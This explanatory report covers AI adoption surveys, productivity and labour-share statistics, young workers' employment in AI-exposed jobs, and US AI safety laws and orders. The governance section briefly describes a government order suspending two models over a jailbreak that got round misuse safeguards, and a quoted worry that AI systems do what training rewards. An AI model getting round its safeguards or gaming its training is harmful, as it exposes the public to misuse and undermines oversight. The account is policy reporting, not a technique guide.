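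Many health care businesses use AI, but some of their workers use it much less than their tasks would suggest. By early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, above the national average. Yet only 16.8% of medical secretaries used it, compared with the 61% predicted by a common method based on the tasks in a job. Researchers found similar gaps where privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes matter a lot. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double the predicted rate.

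Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The researchers take this as a sign that use will deepen with practice, but part of the difference may be that the keenest people started first.

Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% every day. In a July survey of 1,106 workers by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. Losing one task is far from losing a job, but this kind of change might show up in employment figures later.

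### Why the surveys disagree

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. This is much higher than the Census Bureau's figure.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | Any business function, last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
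| Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US workers (St. Louis Fed) | Generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Any use at work | February 2026 | 50% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Daily use at work | February 2026 | 13% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose a town has 90 shops with 5 employees each and 10 companies with 300 employees each. If 18 shops and 4 companies use AI, then 22% of the town's businesses use it, but those businesses employ 37% of its workers. A survey that includes many large firms, or weights firms by number of employees, will produce a higher figure than one that counts every firm equally.

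Survey results also depend on who answers. The person who fills in the Census form may not know that half the sales team uses a chatbot, while an employee knows about their own use but probably not about anyone else's. Definitions also differ between surveys. Brookings cites an official British figure of about 9% of businesses using AI in 2023 and private surveys that put it at 39% in 2025, but that rise reflects both real growth and a different definition. Comparing a survey with its own earlier results is safest. By that measure, the Census Bureau's figures under the new wording and the St. Louis Fed's figures have both risen, though not every survey of workers shows a steady rise.

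### What companies have noticed

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. For the next three years they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

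Executives who report "no impact" from AI may be missing a small one. If AI raised output per worker by 1%, few would notice, because exchange rates, a lost customer or a cold winter can easily move the figure by more. Executives expect a gain of about 0.5% a year, so some could report no impact again in 2029 even if that forecast is right.

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had decreased employment, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok reads this as good news so far, but most of the firms reporting no change were not using AI. If all the firms reporting a change were among the roughly 18% that used AI, about one in four AI-using firms had changed its headcount, with about as many increases as decreases. The answers are also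 rather noisy. Two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported a change when only about 5% were using AI, perhaps because some had tried it and stopped.

Later surveys find more enthusiasm. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey of executives at typical US firms. The executives reported positive effects on productivity and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. The gains seemed to come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs. But measured gains were smaller than executives perceived, much as the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

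Much of the difference seems to lie between workers' gains and their firms' results. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) quotes workplace consultant Brian Elliott, who says employees report gains while their companies see hardly any results. One personnel executive inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Banks are holding back partly because they might have to pay if an AI agent buys something a customer did not want.

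According to The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, developers with AI coding tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. The paper also reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, but only one in four has changed how people work to make the most of it. These figures come from other people's studies, and a technology company paid for the review.

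Torsten Slok of Apollo told clients that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector. He cites flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large listed companies other than the seven technology giants. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a firm produces 10% more per worker and competition forces its prices down by about as much, its revenue per worker stays flat even though it has become more productive.

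### The productivity J-curve

Flat results could also mean that firms are in the early dip of the productivity J-curve described by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. The dip arises because national accounts count a new machine as investment but mostly treat the cost of reorganising as a running expense.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and rebuild the ordering system around AI. The firm now makes 90 units a year with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new system is worth as much as the units those ten workers would have made, the firm's true output is unchanged, but the statistics leave out a tenth of it. In the third year, all 100 workers make units again, and the firm produces 115. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, although the true gain is 15%.

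The statistics understate growth while firms are increasing their spending on reorganisation and overstate it when they cut back. In the firm's second year, this spending is steady and the statistics correctly show zero growth.

The theory is hard to refute with productivity figures alone because it can explain slow growth as investment and fast growth as the return on it. Testing it would require data on how much firms spend on reorganisation, which the accounts leave out. The surveys suggest that most firms have not spent much yet. If only one organisation in four has changed how it works, much of the dip may still be to come.

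### Productivity growth since 2019

The American figures show no dip at present. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to revised figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rise during the quarter itself was about 1.2%, which would amount to 4.9% if the same pace lasted a year.

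| US output per hour, nonfarm business | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Current business cycle, since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Previous business cycle, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Economists usually compare whole business cycles because productivity swings during recessions and recoveries. Growth of 2.3% a year instead of 1.5% for almost seven years has left output per hour about 5% higher than the old pace would have. But this has only returned growth to roughly its long-run average after a weak decade. Growth over the latest year was hardly faster than over the whole cycle, which is not what one would expect if AI were adding more each year.

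The improvement is also uneven. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year, while productivity at nonfinancial corporations, which include the technology giants, rose 5.0%.

Single quarters deserve little weight because the estimates get revised. The Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, before better data on output arrived. Brookings notes that early in 2026 the Bureau also cut its count of jobs in March 2025 by nearly 900,000, or about half a percent of the total. A correction like this can raise measured productivity without anyone working differently, because the same output is divided among fewer workers.

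### How much of the growth comes from AI

Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet showing up in national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, Imas concluded that the data were beginning to show these gains.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. The timing supports their view, since ChatGPT appeared three years into the current business cycle, but AI could now be sustaining growth that would otherwise have faded. They expect large and lasting effects eventually, with most of the transition still to come.

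Investment in AI can raise output before its use does. A new data centre counts as output in the year it is built, even if its customers never become more productive. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed indicators to distinguish investment-led growth from broader changes in productivity and jobs. Its staff saw limited signs of the broader changes, while financial markets had responded strongly to news about AI.

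As a rough calculation, if 45% of workers use AI for 1.5 hours a week, the average across all workers is about 0.7 hours. If each of those hours does the work of an hour and a half, AI saves about 0.8% of a 40-hour week. If workers put all the saved time to good use, that adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, roughly a tenth of recent growth. The 1.5 hours comes from executives and the speed-up is a guess, so the answer could easily be half or twice as large.

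Forecasts for the next decade multiply similar quantities. In the best known, from 2024, Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years, the saving in labour costs on each task, and labour's share of costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula that year.

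| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gain is in total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital together. None of the formula's inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so the forecasts differ tenfold. Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula in their scenarios for 2030 and get gains from 0.7% to 13.4% over six years. The formula is mostly a way of organising the disagreement, since the result depends on what each economist thinks AI will be able to do and how fast firms will use it.

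Acemoglu's inputs came from evidence on AI tools from 2023 and early 2024, so his forecast is now mainly of historical interest. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. Unless those tasks make up a small part of the economy, his 20% looks too low. The rough saving of 0.8% would already exceed his ten-year total, although the two measures differ somewhat and the 0.8% assumes that no saved time is wasted.

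By October 2026 Acemoglu was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a debate reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He still doubts the way companies are developing it, and thinks the laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence", systems that do what their training rewards and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. The MIT Stone Center quotes him calling the sale of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

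AI agents will make reported hours of use a poorer guide to AI's effects. An employee who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works unattended for the rest of the day would report ten minutes of use.

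## Who has received the gains so far

American output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation rose 0.7%. A worker whose pay and benefits come to $40 an hour therefore gained 28 cents, but would have gained 96 cents if compensation had kept up with output per hour. The labour share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947.

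Owners did much better than workers. Nonfinancial corporations made 18.7% more profit per unit of output than a year earlier. Their labour cost per unit fell 0.8% because output per hour grew faster than hourly pay, which rose about 4% before inflation.

The gap is wider over a longer period. In the econjared blog post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites a calculation that hourly wages have risen 3% since the end of 2019, after inflation, and profits 50%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it sets pay for one hour of work against total profits, which grow with the economy. Business output grew by about 20% over those years, so profits would have risen by roughly that much if their share of output had stayed the same.

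The AI boom has helped some workers who may never use the technology. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that data-centre building has kept construction and manufacturing busy. Real hourly compensation in manufacturing rose 1.7% over the year, although output per hour fell slightly. But much of the equipment is imported. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. Data centres also compete for loans with homebuyers, who already face expensive mortgages.

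### Whether AI has lowered the labour share

The labour share stayed around 63% in the late twentieth century and began to fall in the early 2000s, two decades before ChatGPT. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, compares the latest fall, to 1.6 percentage points below the pre-pandemic level, with earlier ones. Before 2000 the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The economists find that its path since 2020 looks much like the early part of that pattern. If they are right, it may recover in a long enough expansion, though it hardly did after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

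Bernstein is more concerned, because the labor share has been falling while unemployment is low. In most earlier business cycles, low unemployment gave workers the power to push for higher pay.

The New York Fed economists also checked whether the economy had simply shifted towards industries that pay a smaller share of their output to workers. If hospitals pay workers 70% of their output and oil companies pay 30%, a move from hospitals to oil lowers workers' share of national output even if neither industry changes the share it pays. They found that such shifts explain almost none of the fall between 2019 and 2024, which happened within industries. This pattern would be expected if firms everywhere were automating, but also if they were raising prices faster than pay. So the finding doesn't rule out AI as a cause, and the data end before most of the recent growth in its use.

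Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the divergence largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, reduced hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies. In the 1990s a few large firms also gained first, and then cheaper software spread and wages rose, but he sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable. He doesn't think the labour share has a floor, even at 50%.

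Part of the decline in labor's share may come from how it is measured. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken points out that the official measure counts customs duties as income, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If a firm's income is 100 and workers get 60, a new duty of 5 passed on in the price raises the total to 105 and lowers the measured share from 60% to 57%, even though the workers and the owner still receive the same amounts.

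Removing taxes such as duties from the calculation matters because duties have risen sharply. With these taxes removed, Prakken finds that the labour share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between ChatGPT's appearance and the first quarter of 2026, when his data end. He expects AI agents to lower the share eventually, because they are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly getting cheaper.

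Tax avoidance exaggerates the long-term fall in the labour share. A dentist who owns a practice can take $300,000 a year as salary, or $150,000 as salary and $150,000 as profit. Changes to the American tax code have made the second arrangement more attractive, and it lowers the labour share even though the work is the same. Bernstein cites Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such switches. Correcting for them would not make ordinary workers look better off, since the people who reclassify their pay mostly have high incomes.

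Generative AI cannot have caused the fall that came before late 2022, and Prakken's measure shows no fall after that, at least until this spring. The totals are better evidence that owners have been gaining at workers' expense for a generation than that AI is responsible.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

AI could still be hurting groups too small to affect the totals. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August. It uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and follows employment in each group by age.

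The data show no widespread displacement of workers. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. That shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

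Employers reduced young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI mostly by hiring less. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose these jobs has fallen at least as much as it has for young workers in other jobs. The researchers also used data on whether people ask Claude to carry out a task or to help with it. Young people's employment fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over, and held steady or grew in jobs where they mostly ask for help.

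One explanation is that language models reproduce what people learn from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. They are worse at what people learn from ten years of dealing with difficult clients. The data fit this explanation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

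Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether each of these explained the change in young workers' employment by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table gives that change from November 2022 to June 2026 for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

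| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the −8 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have fared worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted university years during the pandemic. Or AI may replace precisely what graduates learn, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

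The timing is also hard to interpret. Early in the pandemic, exposed occupations gained ground on the others, by about 13 points as of mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

I think the most serious doubt is about the size of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and may have been zero. In the payroll data, it was 13 points over the same period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some of the missing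 young workers may be at small companies outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to the whole economy.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two other American studies. Johnston and Makridis find that employment grew in sectors with more exposure to AI. Tucker finds that hiring of people early in their careers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have begun earlier. Both could be right, because an industry can add workers overall while hiring fewer beginners.

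Reports from other rich countries are similar. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) finds that young people in Sweden are losing ground in AI-related fields while older workers' employment rises, but it attributes the overall drop in job adverts mostly to a weak economy. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* finds little evidence of a large effect, but some signs that jobs in AI-exposed occupations have become harder to find.

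### Fewer openings without fewer jobs

A French study shows that hiring can fall sharply while total employment hardly changes. *Generative AI*, published in October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires in the most exposed occupations, such as translators and journalists, were 28% below their November 2022 level by March 2026, compared with 7.5% below in the least exposed. Exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year.

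But departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A group of firms that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its young staff would shrink by only five a year. This may be why Bergeaud and colleagues find no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and the rest.

The two falls probably reinforce each other. A translator who sees few vacancies stays in her job, so it never opens up for anyone else. Such a market is fairly safe for people with jobs but hard on those trying to get in. AI or a weak economy could have started this, and the hiring figures would look much the same either way.

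### What happens at firms that adopt AI

A better test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They compared pay changes since ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users.

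There was no difference in earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people, cut more jobs or change the mix of people they hired. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI did fall in Denmark, as in the United States, but it did not fall more at firms that had adopted AI. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for this decline.

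Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) find the opposite in the United States. Their paper, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, follows 62 million workers at 285,000 firms through their online résumés. After a firm adopted generative AI, its junior employment fell sharply compared with that of other firms, while its senior employment hardly changed.

The two studies define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard count workplaces that encourage staff to use a chatbot, while Hosseini and Lichtinger count firms that advertise for people to build AI into their operations. An accounting firm that gives everyone a chatbot may still need its trainees, but one that hires engineers to automate its bookkeeping may not. The American firms are also likely to differ in other ways, since a company recruiting AI engineers may already have been planning a smaller, more senior staff.

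Bharat Chandar, one of the three *Canaries* researchers, and Klein Teeselink try to deal with that problem in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026). They study the foreign branches of companies that adopt AI, using data from 41 countries that include 154 million employment records. If a branch in Lisbon gets AI because its head office in Chicago wanted it, conditions in Lisbon are less likely to be the reason.

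The junior share of the workforce falls in these branches mainly because they add senior staff. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds ten seniors, its junior share drops from 40% to 36%, though no junior has lost a job. Total employment seems to grow modestly. So one can't infer from a falling junior share that AI is replacing juniors, although young people miss out on the growth.

Companies' own accounts of how AI affects jobs also need some care. Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area manufacturing and services firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, but this may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, and concludes that AI's total effect on employment can't yet be determined.

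### Anthropic's own reading

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published a synthesis of the company's research in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that customers automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

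McCrory's explanation is that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, and no occupation consists only of tasks that Claude handles. Amodei forecasts heavy white-collar job losses, which he said in 2025 could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The two views can be reconciled because McCrory is describing 2026 and Amodei is predicting what much better systems will do. McCrory also concedes that his account could change if AI began to automate innovation itself.

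McCrory agrees that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened. Unemployment figures are badly suited to detecting this because statisticians assign unemployed people to occupations by their last job. A graduate who wants to be a paralegal but has never had a job isn't assigned to any occupation. If she works in a café instead, she counts as employed in a job with little exposure to AI. Neither case changes the unemployment rate for paralegals.

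### Pay, and who gains most from AI's help

So far there is little sign that any productivity gains from AI have raised the pay of the people who use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has grown at much the same rate in occupations exposed to AI and in other occupations, for both younger and older workers. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. The payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so they may miss some of the gains.

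In Denmark, even people who used chatbots every day, or who said that AI saved them a lot of time, earned no more than similar people who didn't. If AI saved an average worker 0.8% of the working week, as the rough American calculation suggested, and employers passed all of it on, the pay rise would be too small for the study to detect. But that doesn't explain the result well for the heaviest users, who should have gained more.

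Most Danish users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks at work. Some of these tasks are new, such as checking what a chatbot has written or drawing up rules for its use. About 8% of users had taken on such new tasks where the employer took no initiative, and 17% where it did. A research review by ETF (2026), an EU training agency, found that changes like these within jobs are the most common effect. Employers have therefore probably received much of any extra work chatbots made possible. Nobody has yet traced it into Danish firms' profits, because the financial records available to Humlum and Vestergaard end in 2022.

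The clearest gains in pay went to people who changed occupation. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved, often into IT support or office work, where formal qualifications matter less. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few moved to raise the average. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job, so chatbots may have caused only part of these gains.

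Within a job, experiments such as the customer-support study have mostly found that AI helps novices more than experts. In McCrory's evidence, however, people who know a field well succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. The kind of work probably explains the difference. A new support agent with a good script can match an experienced colleague, but someone who doesn't know tax law can't tell when the model gets it wrong.

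AI can also help novices without leading employers to hire more of them. If it lets a first-year analyst work as fast as a third-year one, a bank might hire more first-years because they are cheaper, or it might give the same tool to its third-years and hire nobody. The payroll data suggest that employers in exposed occupations have leaned towards the latter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson that explains how AI could raise or lower pay. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry and leaves the difficult judgements, fewer people can do what remains, so there are fewer bookkeepers and each earns more. If it takes over the judgements and leaves the data entry, almost anyone can do the job and pay falls. Both effects may be occurring in different occupations and cancelling each other out. Pay is also slow to change, since employers rarely cut it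 and often review it only once a year.

### Benefits that incomes don't show

People can gain from AI without earning more. A tenant who asks a free chatbot how to recover a deposit, instead of paying a lawyer for an hour, is better off by most of the lawyer's fee. National accounts would show only the drop in the lawyer's income.

Economists estimate the value of free products by offering people money to stop using them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and published their estimate in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. American users wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month. Across about 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion for 2024, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. Each regular user's share was nearly $1,200 a year, about twice what a full-time worker earning $40 an hour gained from the latest rise in real compensation.

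People can't spend this benefit as income, and a few people who value the tool very highly can raise the average. The estimate also values each person's use separately. A job applicant might pay a good deal to keep a chatbot that polishes her letters, but if every applicant has one, no more of them get hired. Still, even if the true figure is half as large, it is probably one of the larger benefits ordinary Americans have had from AI so far, and the labour share doesn't include any of it.

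### Outside the rich countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from North America and western Europe, although developing countries have about 80% of the world's workers. Research on developing countries mostly measures what AI could do rather than what it has done. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* finds that workers in low-income countries are much less exposed to AI than those in rich ones, with middle-income countries in between. Workers in low-income countries are more likely to do jobs like roofing and less likely to do jobs like payroll administration. The analysis covers 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, according to eTrade for all, which republished it, and predicts that the effects will arrive more gradually in poorer countries.

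Low exposure to AI protects a roofer's job, but it also means AI does little to make the roofer more productive. A country with many such jobs can therefore avoid disruption and still fall further behind richer countries. Even where average exposure is low, some people work in call centres and back offices that serve foreign companies. Their work is as exposed as any in Europe and often pays better than the local alternatives. A payroll clerk in a town with unreliable electricity may be safe for years, while one in the capital who works for a London firm competes with the same software as a clerk in London.

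## Whether legislatures, courts and agencies can keep pace

So far AI seems to have changed who gets hired more than how many people have jobs, which may give governments some time to prepare for larger effects. How well they use that time depends on how fast public bodies can act and what they do when they hurry. Since 2024, American governments have produced a law that took nearly two years and an order that took effect in an evening.

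### Three state laws

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent disasters caused by the most powerful AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to develop a framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025, was signed on 29 September and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

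The veto delayed California's legislation by about a year, but it may also have helped produce agreement. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the state senate passed the new bill by 37 votes to 0. It is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve, because the second bill also required less of the companies.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The technology industry pressed for weaker duties during those six months and got some of what it wanted (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Illinois was quicker. Its House voted unanimously for a similar bill in late May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker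 signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws, which follow one template. They cover developers of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. The penalty there for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for these companies.

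Three states agreed on nearly the same rules in a little over nine months, partly because the later ones could copy the earlier ones. That is very fast compared with Ogburn's accident laws but slow compared with AI. The first Illinois audits will come almost four years after Wiener's first bill. By Amodei's account, AI models took about that long to learn to write most of the code at the major AI companies.

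A threshold set in arithmetic operations can also go out of date. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the law may not cover that model until legislators change the number. These laws are also about catastrophes, and none of the duties in their shared template concerns jobs, pay or competition, so they are weak evidence of how fast a legislature would act on the division of income.

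### Orders and accords

A president can move much faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

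Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21pm without details of the concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which testers had used to find minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had the most to lose, which is a reason for caution about its account, but it later got its models back, and no one has announced that it rebuilt them first.

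The order was blunt partly because it relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. The government therefore banned use by nationality, although an American criminal could exploit the same jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate its customers by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

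Anthropic promised to give federal agencies early access to future models, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. So work on measuring the problem began after the government had acted on it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports a milder intervention at OpenAI, which the government asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

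Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that this would also benefit Anthropic, which already pays for extensive testing, because a legal requirement to test would burden smaller rivals more. The company's interest is a reason to examine closely how the tests would work, but its complaint about process could still be valid.

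The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and, in the White House's words, "will aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December auditing requirement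 just by signing a contract.

| Measure | Decision | First duties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from January 2028) | Yes |
| Order on Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | Within hours | Yes |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | No |

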